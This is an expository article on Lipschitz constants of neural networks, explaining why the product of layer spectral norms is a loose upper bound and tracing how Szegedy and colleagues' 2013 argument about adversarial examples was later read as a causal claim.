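# Why products of layer spectral norms overstate the Lipschitz constants of trained neural networks

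## Lipschitz constants and the product bound

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a list of class scores. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in the input. If the constant is 5, moving any input by a distance of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5.

Much of the interest in this number comes from adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave that name to inputs that have been changed too little for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. They took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label, and searched for the shortest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see.

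A network with a small enough Lipschitz constant could not fail like this, because its output could not move far enough. But Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. People therefore use upper bounds. The easiest to compute is the product of the layers' spectral norms. On trained networks this product is usually much larger than the Lipschitz constant, so a large product does not by itself show that a network is fragile.

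### The constant as a largest slope

Write ‖v‖ for the Euclidean length of a vector v. The global Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. The local Lipschitz constant is the smallest such L when x and y both have to lie in a small region, usually a ball around a data point. The function x² shows how different the two can be. Its slope is 2x, so its local constant is 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and 20 on the interval from −10 to 10, and it has no finite global constant at all.

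For a function with many inputs and outputs, the slope becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, J(x), which holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input at the point x. A tiny step v in the input moves the output by approximately J(x)v, and the size of that change depends on the direction of v. The spectral norm of a matrix A, written ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and it equals the largest singular value of A. For example, a matrix that triples one axis and halves the other has spectral norm 3. So ‖J(x)‖ is the network's sensitivity at x to a tiny step in the worst direction.

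The global Lipschitz constant is the supremum of this sensitivity over all inputs:

L = sup ‖J(x)‖.

L cannot be larger than the supremum of ‖J‖, because as the input moves along a straight line from x to y, the output moves at most ‖J‖ times as fast at each point. The total distance the output moves is therefore at most that supremum times ‖x − y‖. L cannot be smaller either, because a tiny step from any x in the direction that J(x) stretches most moves the output ‖J(x)‖ times as far, up to an error that vanishes as the step shrinks. Many networks have kinks where the Jacobian does not exist, but the kinks have zero volume and can be left out of the supremum. The same identity gives the local constant on any convex region, including a ball, which is the usual case. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the convexity condition explicitly.

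### Deriving the product bound

A ReLU network alternates linear layers with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. The k-th linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W_k and adds a fixed bias vector. The ReLUs then replace each negative entry with zero and leave the rest unchanged. A network with K linear layers has K − 1 rounds of ReLUs between them.

For a given input, each ReLU is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. The record of which units are on and which are off is the activation pattern of that input. For the units after layer k, put the record on the diagonal of a matrix D_k(x) that has zeros everywhere else. The chain rule then gives the Jacobian as a plain product of matrices:

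J(x) = W_K D_{K−1}(x) W_{K−1} ⋯ D_1(x) W_1.

The biases have dropped out, although they still help to decide which units are on.

The rest takes one inequality, ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖. It holds because B stretches a vector by at most ‖B‖, and A stretches the result by at most ‖A‖. Apply it to the whole chain. Each mask D_k(x) only keeps entries or deletes them, so its spectral norm is at most 1, and what remains is

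‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_K‖ ‖W_{K−1}‖ ⋯ ‖W_1‖.

The right-hand side, called the product bound, does not depend on x, so it bounds the sensitivity at every input and therefore the global Lipschitz constant.

The same argument works for any 1-Lipschitz activation function, such as tanh, and for max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. Some popular activations have constants slightly above 1. Luo and colleagues put GELU's at about 1.13, so a dozen GELU layers multiply the bound by about 4.3. Batch normalization, a rescaling step common in image networks, is a fixed linear map after training, and Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, merge it with the neighbouring layer before taking the norm. A residual block, which adds its input x to a computed term φ(x), contributes a factor of one plus the constant of φ.

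Self-attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind language models, is an exception because it has no finite global Lipschitz constant. It multiplies functions of the input by one another, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows. A standard transformer therefore has no finite product bound.

### Computing each factor

Power iteration is the standard way to estimate the spectral norm of an ordinary weight matrix W. It starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by W and by the transpose of W and rescales it to length 1. The vector turns toward the direction that W stretches most, and the factor by which W stretches it approaches ‖W‖. Luo and colleagues give the error after T rounds as of order (σ₂/σ₁)^T, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the largest and second largest singular values, so the method is slow when these two values are close.

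Power iteration also approaches the spectral norm from below, since no vector can stretch by more than the maximum. Stopping early gives an estimate that is too small, and a product of such estimates may not be an upper bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) warns that this creates false guarantees, and *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) raises the same objection to power-iteration estimates for convolutions. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) offers one remedy. Its method replaces the matrix G with G\*G (the conjugate transpose of G times G) N times, then takes the square root of the sum of squared entries and raises it to the power 1/2^N. The result is never below the true norm. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, it gives 2.24 with no rounds, 2.03 after one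 and 2.001 after two.

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across an image. This operation is linear, so it has a matrix and a spectral norm, but the matrix is enormous. Singla and Feizi (2019) calculate in *Fantastic Four* that the matrix for a typical first layer on a 224 × 224 colour image has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns. A common shortcut reshapes the kernel into a small matrix, with one row per output channel, and takes the norm of that instead. This norm measures how much the layer can stretch a single patch of the image. Because patches overlap, one pixel affects several outputs, so the full layer can stretch an image by more than this norm.

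Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that the reshaped norm is only a lower bound on the norm of the convolution, so a product of uncorrected reshaped norms is not a product bound. Singla and Feizi showed that multiplying the reshaped norm by √(hw), for a kernel h pixels high and w wide, gives an upper bound. The first layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has 7 × 7 kernels, so the multiplier is 7. The exact norm of that layer is 15.92. The reshaped norm is about 4.1, which is too small by a factor of almost four, and the upper bound is 28.89, which is too large by a factor of 1.8.

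The exact spectral norm of a convolutional layer is practical to compute. If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform breaks the layer's huge matrix into many small ones, one per spatial frequency, whose singular values together are those of the whole layer. In the experiments of *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018), limiting the norms this way took 11,004 seconds for 10,000 training batches, compared with 14,490 seconds for limiting the norm of the reshaped kernel. Scaman and Virmaux avoid building the matrix. They run power iteration on the layer as code and use deep-learning software's automatic differentiation to multiply by the transpose.

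### Product bound, global constant, local constant

The definitions put three quantities in a fixed order:

product bound ≥ global Lipschitz constant ≥ local Lipschitz constant near the data.

The sensitivity ‖J(x)‖ at a data point x is at most the local Lipschitz constant around x. Computing ‖J(x)‖ at many points and keeping the largest value therefore gives a lower bound on the local constant of any region containing those points, on the global constant, and on the product bound.

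Both inequalities can be far from equality, even in a small network. Suppose the first layer doubles the input x₁, halves the input x₂, and applies a ReLU to each, and the second layer then halves the first entry and doubles the second. Each layer's weight matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But the second layer undoes the first layer's scaling, so the network returns each input with negative values set to zero, and its global constant is 1. Near the point (−1, −1), both ReLUs output zero, so the network's output is constant and the local constant is 0.

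Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, made this comparison for a trained network. They trained a ReLU classifier on three overlapping clusters of points in a square, where dense sampling is feasible because there are only two input dimensions. The product bound was 389.1. The largest Jacobian norm was 144.2 over a million points spread across the square and 135.8 over the training points. The looseness factor, which is the upper bound divided by the true constant, was therefore about 2.7 on that square. For larger networks the true constant is unknown, so researchers divide by the best available lower bound instead, which can overstate the factor but not understate it. This hardly matters in extreme cases such as ResNet50, a deeper image classifier, for which Khromov and Singh found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude.

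### From a bound to a certified radius

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant becomes a guarantee when it is combined with the margin, the gap between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the input. The vector of scores then moves by at most L‖δ‖. The most damaging way to spend that movement is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by equal amounts, L‖δ‖/√2 each, which narrows the gap by √2 L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

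‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues give the full proof. Any upper bound on the global constant can replace L. An upper bound on the local constant can too, but only for perturbations that stay inside the region where that bound holds.

Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits gives its top class a score of 5 and the runner-up a score of 2, a margin of 3. If L is 10, the certified radius is 3/(1.414 × 10), or about 0.21. On a 28 × 28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, that covers a change of almost two grey levels out of 255 in every pixel at once. If L is unknown and a product bound of 1,000 is used instead, the certified radius falls to 0.0021, less than one grey level in a single pixel, even though the network is just as resistant to attack as before.

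Tsuzuku and colleagues found something close to this in a small network trained in the ordinary way. Their layerwise bound certified a median radius of 0.012, while the perturbations that the DeepFool attack needed had a median size of 0.97, some 80 times larger. They split this gap into three factors: about 39.9 between the layerwise bound and their estimate of the global constant, 1.13 between the global and local constants, and 1.82 between the local guarantee and the attack. The looseness of the layerwise bound therefore accounted for most of the gap, although 39.9 may be too high because they estimated both constants from the largest gradients they could find.

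A product bound that is small relative to the margin proves that no adversarial example exists within the certified radius, but a large bound proves nothing, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out when they introduced the product bound. The bound's size alone is not meaningful for a classifier, because multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100 makes the bound 100 times larger without changing any prediction or certified radius.

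Showing that a network is fragile requires a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant, which comes from an actual change of input that moves the output a long way. An upper bound, however large, can't show this. Brau and colleagues give an example with ResNet-56, another image classifier, trained without any constraint on its Lipschitz constant. On one test image its margin looked comfortable at 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Rearranging the certificate formula shows that the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 10.2/(1.414 × 0.07), or roughly 100.

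## The 2013 argument from layer norms to instability

Szegedy and colleagues set out the product bound in section 4.3 of the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples. They had already shown that the examples exist and that many of them also fool networks trained with different settings or on different images. In section 4.3 they addressed the narrower fact that a change of small Euclidean length can move the last layer's output a long way. Random noise does this much less readily, and on handwritten digits a network still classified about half of the images correctly under noise larger than the adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to measure how much each layer could stretch a change, and eventually to limit that stretching. They did not try to explain why one network's adversarial examples fool another.

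### One constant per layer

They wrote the network as a chain of layers φ₁, …, φ_K and looked for a number L_k for each layer such that

‖φ_k(x + r) − φ_k(x)‖ ≤ L_k‖r‖

for every input x and every change r. The change that leaves one layer enters the next, so the constants multiply, and L₁L₂⋯L_K bounds the whole network. This argument uses no derivatives, so the kinks in the ReLU need no separate treatment.

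For a linear layer followed by ReLUs, the constant is at most the spectral norm ‖W_k‖, as in the Jacobian derivation.

The 2013 paper gave max-pooling a constant of 1, on the grounds that its Jacobian only selects some of the input's entries, and selecting entries cannot make a vector longer. That is correct when the patches do not overlap. If they do overlap, one entry can be the largest in several patches, and the layer copies it several times. When an entry shared by four patches rises by t, it can raise four outputs by t each. The output vector then moves a distance of 2t, so the constant is 2.

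Contrast normalization, which damps strong responses, was common in image networks at the time. The authors modelled it as

φ(x) = x / (ε + ‖x‖²)^γ,

with ε positive and γ between 0.5 and 1, and gave its constant as at most ε^(−γ). The layer is most sensitive near x = 0, where the denominator is smallest and the layer simply multiplies its input by about ε^(−γ). This factor depends heavily on the settings. With γ = 0.5, it is 1 if ε is 1 and 10 if ε is 0.01.

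For convolutions, the 2013 argument uses the Fourier decomposition that *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* later turned into a practical algorithm. A layer with C input channels and D output channels has a D × C matrix at each spatial frequency. The 2013 formula also covers layers with a stride, which compute an output only at every Δ-th position. Skipping positions makes groups of Δ² input frequencies indistinguishable in the output, so each matrix has CΔ² columns instead of C. Computing the norm of a first layer with 3 input channels, 96 output channels and a stride of 4 therefore requires only the norms of 96 × 48 matrices.

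### The AlexNet table

The paper applies this method to AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The paper gives only the bound for each layer; the running product in the last column is calculated from those bounds.

| Layer | Bound on the layer | Running product |
|---|---|---|
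| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

No layer has a bound above 11, but the product of the bounds is about 7.9 × 10⁵. For a margin of 10, the certificate formula gives a radius of 10/(1.414 × 792,792), or about 9 × 10⁻⁶. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to an eight-bit image is 0.0039, which is one grey level in one colour channel of one pixel. This is about 440 times the radius, so the certificate covers no altered eight-bit image. To cover a change of one grey level, the margin would have to be about 4,400.

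Even this product is not quite an upper bound on AlexNet's Lipschitz constant. The network's three pooling layers use 3 × 3 patches spaced two positions apart, so the patches overlap and each layer could contribute a factor of up to 2. The table also leaves out the normalization layers, whose factors could be above or below 1.

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, show how much a product of weight norms can miss in this way. They studied batch normalization as it works during training, when it rescales each feature using the current batch of inputs. They constructed networks in which every weight matrix is orthogonal, so the product of the spectral norms is 1 at any depth, and proved that the Lipschitz constant still grows at least exponentially with the number of layers. Their proof compares two almost identical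 batches, one a matrix with linearly dependent columns and the other a matrix with independent columns. Normalization enlarges the difference layer by layer, until the second batch is far from any matrix with dependent columns, while the first batch's columns remain dependent. The theorem rules out the general assumption that a normalization layer can be counted as 1, but it does not give the size of AlexNet's missing factors, because AlexNet normalizes each image separately.

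Szegedy and colleagues concluded from their table that instability can appear as early as the first convolutional layer, presumably because that layer's entry, 2.75, is greater than 1. But that number depends on the units of the input. Rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 and multiplying the first layer's weights by 255 would make the entry 255 times as large without changing any predictions.

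### An explanation and a warning

Before deriving the bound, section 4.3 states that the network's instability "can be explained by" inspecting the Lipschitz constant of each layer. A caveat after the table weakens this explanation. The computed values are upper bounds, and large bounds do not automatically mean that adversarial examples exist, though small bounds guarantee that none can appear.

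Only the warning follows from the mathematics. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes its table as consistent with the adversarial examples it reports, but any valid upper bounds would be. If a tiny change of input flips a confident prediction, the network's Lipschitz constant must be large relative to the margin, and any valid upper bound must be at least as large. This holds whether the true constant is just below the product of the layer norms or a thousand times smaller, so the table cannot show how much the layers actually compound one another's stretching.

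The statistician Cosma Shalizi noticed the weakness early. He presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, and his slides, published as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), point out that the paper gives only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. He found the constant "not very persuasive as an answer" in any case, because it is a global property and adversarial examples are a local one.

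### From a bound to a regularizer

Szegedy and colleagues ended by suggesting that penalizing each layer's bound during training might improve the network's performance on new data, but they did not test this. In 2017 two groups built training methods on the same idea, with different aims.

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, wanted robustness to adversarial examples. They started from the log-loss, the usual training penalty for classifiers, which can change by at most √2 times the distance that the scores move. If an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the expected loss under attack is then at most

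(expected loss without an attack) + √2 L ε,

where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. From this they concluded that sensitivity to adversarial examples "can be controlled by the Lipschitz constant of the network." That is true if "controlled" means "limited", because a small L leaves the attacker little room. With a large L the inequality has almost no content. For AlexNet's product and an ε of 0.1, it allows the loss to rise by about 112,000, whereas a classifier that gave all 1,000 classes equal probability would have a loss of only 6.9.

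Elsewhere the same authors went further, calling the spectral norm of the weight matrix a critical quantity "governing" the local Lipschitz constant and writing that a network's constant can grow exponentially with depth. Both remarks rest on a layer-by-layer upper bound. The bound grows exponentially with depth when the layer norms exceed 1, but that does not determine how fast the constant itself grows.

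Their method does more than cap the norms. It keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to orthonormal, which holds all the singular values near 1. After each ordinary training step, it replaces W with

(1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

where β is a small positive number. This turns each singular value σ into (1 + β)σ − βσ³, which leaves 1 where it is and pulls nearby values toward it. With β = 0.1, a singular value of 1.2 becomes 1.15 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.83. Convolutions get an extra scaling factor because their patches overlap, and residual blocks take a weighted average of their inputs instead of a sum. Together these changes hold the hidden layers' part of the product at about 1.

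Cisse and colleagues reported that the resulting networks matched the best accuracy at the time on standard image sets and resisted attacks better than ordinary networks. This is evidence that the method as a whole helps, but weaker evidence that ordinary networks fail because their layer norms are large, since the method also raises small singular values and changes how residual blocks combine their inputs.

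Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, had a different target. Their hypothesis was that high sensitivity to changes in the data makes a network perform worse on new data. They derived the product bound for ReLU networks and noted that bounding each layer's norm suffices to bound the sensitivity, which is the direction that the inequality supports. They then added to the training loss the penalty

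(λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + ⋯ + ‖W_K‖²).

Ordinary weight decay penalizes the squares of all the singular values, so it shrinks a matrix in every direction, while this penalty acts only on the largest singular value. For convolutions, Yoshida and Miyato used the norm of the reshaped kernel, which can be smaller than the layer's true norm, so their penalty does not control the actual product bound.

Their experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a VGG network trained with batches of 4,096 images reached 88.5% with the penalty, 86.3% with weight decay and 85.8% with neither. With batches of 64, the advantage was less consistent. For example, a DenseNet on the related CIFAR-100 set reached 70.9% with the penalty and 71.8% with weight decay. The experiments include adversarial training only as another way to improve test accuracy,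 and they don't test whether large norms cause adversarial examples.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) later combined the two aims in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*. Networks trained on adversarial examples often resist attacks much better on their training images than on new ones, and Farnia et al. limited the spectral norms to narrow that gap. For an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, this raised test accuracy under two gradient-based attacks by 9 and 11 percentage points.

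*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) also brought the product into the theory of generalization. The paper used the product divided by the margin to bound the error on new data, and called the product itself the network's "Lipschitz constant".

### From a bound to a cause

In *Deep Neural Networks* (November 2017), Balestriero and Baraniuk made the most explicit causal claim. They stated as a corollary that an "explosion" of the weight norms, together with mappings of very high dimension, causes adversarial examples.

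"Intriguing properties of neural networks" first observes that a tiny input change which completely alters a prediction moves the output much further than the input, so the network cannot be contractive. This is sound and gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The paper then bounds each type of layer from above, multiplies the bounds, and infers the causes of the sensitivity from the factors. That inference fails because a large factor in an upper bound may contribute nothing to the sensitivity.

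For example, the corollary makes high-dimensional mappings appear dangerous because it relies on a loose bound. Balestriero and Baraniuk bounded the constants of ReLU and pooling layers by the number of outputs. For a ReLU layer with 4,096 units, that gives 4,096, where Szegedy and colleagues had correctly given 1. One remedy Balestriero and Baraniuk proposed, letting only a few units fire so that the bound falls to the number of active units, has the same problem, because a ReLU mask has spectral norm 1 whether it keeps ten units or all 4,096.

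Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, traced this argument from Szegedy and colleagues to Cisse and colleagues and called it incomplete. They objected that rescaling a network's output changes its Lipschitz constant but not its predictions or its vulnerability. They argued that the constant does matter during training, because the scale of the output determines how the loss distributes penalties across the training images.

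The stronger reading survived these objections. By 2020, Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, could describe it as the "common belief" that networks with small Lipschitz constants are more robust, and they cited Szegedy and colleagues and Cisse and colleagues among its sources. They also spelled out the chain of reasoning needed to get from layer norms to adversarial examples:

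1. Large layer norms make the global Lipschitz constant large.
2. A large global constant makes the local constants near the data large.
3. Large local constants let the output change sharply enough to flip predictions.

Liang and Huang disputed the first two steps. Neither follows from the product bound, because each quantity in the chain is only an upper bound on the next.

Researchers still commonly link Lipschitz constants to robustness. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes the two as intimately linked and says that networks with smaller constants should be more robust. However, the key step in the proofs of vulnerability it cites is to show that the network's gradient is large at a particular input. A large Lipschitz constant follows from that step rather than being the starting point.

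## Where the product bound loses accuracy

Large spectral norms make the global Lipschitz constant large only if later layers further stretch what earlier layers have stretched. The product bound assumes that they do, and its derivation loses accuracy in two steps. Replacing ‖AB‖ with ‖A‖‖B‖ ignores the directions in which A and B stretch, and replacing each mask D_k(x) with the number 1 ignores which ReLUs are on. Small examples that can be worked out by hand show how much each step can loosen the bound.

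### Misaligned layers

The earlier network whose second layer undid the first layer's scaling had a looseness factor of 4. More extreme weights make the error larger. Take two layers without biases, with the weight matrices

W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10),

where diag lists the entries on the diagonal and every other entry is zero. Each matrix has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But W₂W₁ is the identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, so the looseness factor is 100. Putting ReLUs between the layers does not change this, because both are on at any input with two positive coordinates.

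Repeating the pair compounds the error. Two pairs have a product bound of 10,000, and five pairs (ten layers) have a bound of 10¹⁰, but the network still returns every positive input unchanged. If every layer were diag(10, 0.1) instead, the spectral norms and the bound would be the same, but the network would magnify some changes by 10¹⁰.

In the general case, the bound's accuracy depends on the layers' singular vectors. Every matrix W has a unit vector v that it stretches most, called its leading right singular vector. It maps v to ‖W‖u, where the unit vector u is its leading left singular vector. The first layer's largest output change points along u₁, and the second layer stretches v₂ most, so their combined stretch reaches ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ only if u₁ and v₂ point in the same or opposite directions.

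The product bound in effect assumes that the worst-case directions of consecutive layers line up exactly, as Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They also describe the opposite extreme, using two layers that each have one very large singular value and the rest close to zero. The first layer greatly magnifies a perturbation along its top input direction, v₁, and maps it to the output direction u₁. If u₁ is perpendicular to v₂, the second layer's top input direction, the second layer shrinks the perturbation to almost nothing.

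If the smaller singular values are exactly zero, the loss has a simple formula:

‖W₂DW₁‖ = ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ |⟨v₂, Du₁⟩|.

Here D is the ReLU mask between the layers. The last factor, the overlap, is the sum of the products of matching entries of v₂ and u₁ over the units that are on.

Turning units off can increase the overlap. Take u₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. With both units on, the overlap is ½ − ½ = 0, and the second layer cancels the first layer's output. With the second unit off, the overlap is ½, so the two layers together reach half of the product bound. In general, the overlap is largest when the mask keeps either all the positive products of matching entries in u₁ and v₂ or all the negative ones.

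### The 1/π estimate

Scaman and Virmaux calculated how large this overlap can be when neighbouring layers are unrelated. In Lemma 2, they draw u and v independently and uniformly from the unit vectors in n dimensions. As n grows, the overlap under the best possible mask converges to 1/π, or about 0.318.

A random unit vector in n dimensions behaves like n independent standard normal numbers divided by √n. The sum of the positive products is therefore close to the average positive part of UV, where U and V are independent standard normal numbers. Since UV is positive half the time, this average is half of E|U| × E|V|. Both E|U| and E|V| equal √(2/π), so the result is ½ × 2/π = 1/π.

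Without a mask, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so the typical overlap is 1/√n, or about 0.03 for a layer of 1,000 units. Random layers therefore reach the maximum overlap of 1/π only with the most favourable mask.

Theorem 3 in the same paper extends this to a whole network. Let a_k be the largest overlap, over all masks, between the leading left singular vector of W_k and the leading right singular vector of W_{k+1}. Let r_k be the second largest singular value of W_k divided by the largest. The Lipschitz constant is then at most the product bound multiplied by one factor for each round of ReLUs:

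√[(1 − r_k − r_{k+1}) a_k² + r_k + r_{k+1} + r_k r_{k+1}].

When the ratios r_k are negligible, this factor is a_k, which is about 1/π for random leading vectors. A network with five linear layers has four ReLU layers, so in this case its product bound is too large by a factor of at least π⁴, or about 97.

This conclusion depends heavily on the ratios. The table gives the theorem's factor when every a_k is 1/π and every layer has the same ratio r.

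| Second singular value ÷ first (r) | Factor per round of ReLUs | Guaranteed looseness, five linear layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 97 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | none |

A ratio of 0.4 already removes almost all of the theorem's guarantee. The product bound may still be very loose, but the theorem cannot prove it, because a perturbation that misses the next layer's leading direction may lie along another direction that the layer stretches nearly as much.

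Scaman and Virmaux warned that real networks may break both assumptions, because training links the singular vectors of different layers and the second singular value may not be small. They regarded the π⁴ figure as the best improvement one could hope for. The predicted decline appeared on networks they built to fit the assumptions, with random singular vectors and 100 units per layer. SeqLip, their tighter bound, accounts for alignment between neighbouring layers. On a trained five-layer network, the product bound was only 1.8 times as large as SeqLip.

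*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracks the singular values and vectors of the weights in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a Transformer language model during training. In these networks, the leading singular vectors of neighbouring layers aligned slightly early in training, and the alignment then became more diffuse. This diffuse alignment is fairly close to the independence that Lemma 2 assumes. In a plain fully connected network, however, the middle layers stayed aligned throughout training when the training images had correct labels. When the labels were random, the alignment appeared and then vanished. So misalignment may loosen the product bound less than the random model predicts when a network has learned real structure in its data.

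The same measurements partly support the assumption about singular values. The largest singular values grew disproportionately during training, and stronger weight decay concentrated each matrix in fewer directions. This does not establish the single dominant direction that Theorem 3 requires. The measurements also compare singular vectors without applying the ReLU mask, so they do not give the overlaps a_k.

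Barsbey and colleagues included the masks. They trained small digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 300 units and reduced the rank of those layers step by step. The product of the spectral norms rose as expected, but the alignment between layers followed no consistent pattern. Dividing the product bound by a fixed factor per layer would therefore not give a good estimate of the constant. In a separate experiment, penalizing alignment during training made compressible networks noticeably harder to attack, which suggests that alignment affects a network's actual sensitivity as well as the accuracy of the bound.

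### Activation patterns that no input produces

The overlaps above assume that the ReLUs can take any combination of on and off, but in a real network the input and the earlier layers decide the combination. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, illustrate part of this problem with functions of the form σ(μx) − σ(λx), where σ is the activation. With μ = 2, λ = 1 and ReLUs, the function is

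f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x).

The first layer's weights are 2 and 1, with norm √5, and the second layer's are 1 and −1, with norm √2. The product bound is √10, or about 3.16.

The derivation of the bound used only that the activation's slope lies between −1 and 1. If slopes of −1 were possible, f could have a slope of 2 + 1 = 3. A ReLU's slope is never negative, so the largest slope any on–off combination allows is 2, with the first unit on and the second off. No input produces that combination, because both units are on when x is positive and off when x is negative. f(x) is therefore x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

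In larger networks, the impossible combinations can greatly outnumber the possible ones. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 units in each hidden layer. Each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane, and 20 lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions. Theorem 3 takes its maximum over all 1,048,576 conceivable on-off patterns for that layer, although at most 211 of them can occur.

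A first layer with many inputs may not restrict which ReLUs can be active together. If it has no more units than inputs and its rows of weights are linearly independent, its inputs can produce any set of values at the units, and therefore any activation pattern. A layer of 100 units reading 784 pixels usually meets this condition. The restrictions then arise deeper in the network, where each layer receives only the outputs of earlier ReLUs.

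Kuang and colleagues give an extreme case with two units in a row:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

Suppose a network has two ReLU units, y = max(0, 1000x) and z = max(0, −1000y), and outputs z. The product bound is 1000 × 1000 = 10⁶. The true constant is 0, because y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive and z is 0 for every x. The network could reach the bound only if both units were on at once, which would require y to be both positive and negative.

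A unit that is off for every input, like the second one here, is dead. It receives no gradient during training, so without weight decay its weights stay fixed, and they still count toward the layer's spectral norm. Suppose a dead unit's incoming weights form a vector of length 50 and the rest of the layer has spectral norm 5. The layer's norm is then at least 50, and deleting the unit would cut the product bound at least tenfold without changing any output.

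Finding such units can be hard, because a unit may be sensitive only within a narrow window. Kuang and colleagues describe a construction of which this is an instance:

z = 10⁶ × ReLU(1 − ReLU(s − 2)),

where s is the output of an earlier unit. When s is below 2, z is fixed at 10⁶, and when s is above 3, z is fixed at 0. Between 2 and 3, z falls a million times as fast as s rises. If some input brings s into that window, this part of the network is extremely steep, and if none does, it is flat. The weights in this formula cannot settle the matter. That takes the range of s, which depends on everything before it.

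### Biases that line units up or keep them apart

Biases do not appear in the product bound, but they determine where each ReLU switches on, so they can change the true Lipschitz constant. Kuang and colleagues show in Theorem 2.2 that, for both ReLU and tanh, there are networks with one input, d hidden units and one output whose product bound is proportional to d. Depending on the biases alone, the true constant of these networks can be anything from 0 to a value also proportional to d.

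Their ReLU construction, for an even number d of hidden units, is

f(x) = −ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(x + b₂) − ReLU(x + b₃) + ⋯ + ReLU(x + b_d).

All the incoming weights are 1 and the outgoing weights alternate between −1 and 1. With d hidden units, each layer has spectral norm √d, so the product bound is d whatever the biases are.

If every bias is 1, each negative term cancels the positive term beside it. The output is always zero, so the true Lipschitz constant is also zero.

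If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the 50 units with negative outgoing weights switch on at x = −1, and the 50 with positive outgoing weights switch on at x = 1. Between those points, only the units with negative outgoing weights are on, so f has a slope of −50. Beyond x = 1, the slopes of the two groups cancel again. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 50.

The true constant is 1 if the biases are staggered. Suppose the first pair of units switches on at −1 and 1, the second pair at 1 and 3, the third at 3 and 5, and so on. Only one pair is uncancelled at a time, so the slope is never steeper than −1. The output still falls by 100 in total, but over a range of 100 instead of 2.

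These three networks have the same weight matrices and the same product bound, but their Lipschitz constants are 0, 50 and 1. Even the largest constant is only half the bound, because the vectors of incoming and outgoing weights are perpendicular and no mask can recover more than half the product of their norms.

The effect also occurs without the ReLU's sharp corner. Kuang and colleagues' tanh version uses m pairs of units, which together compute m(tanh x − tanh(x + t)) and have a product bound of 2m. When the bias t is 0, the pairs cancel completely. When t is 1, the slope at x = 0 is m × tanh²(1), or about 0.58m. Any method that uses only the weights must allow for the worst possible biases, including the much more elaborate bounds based on semidefinite programming.

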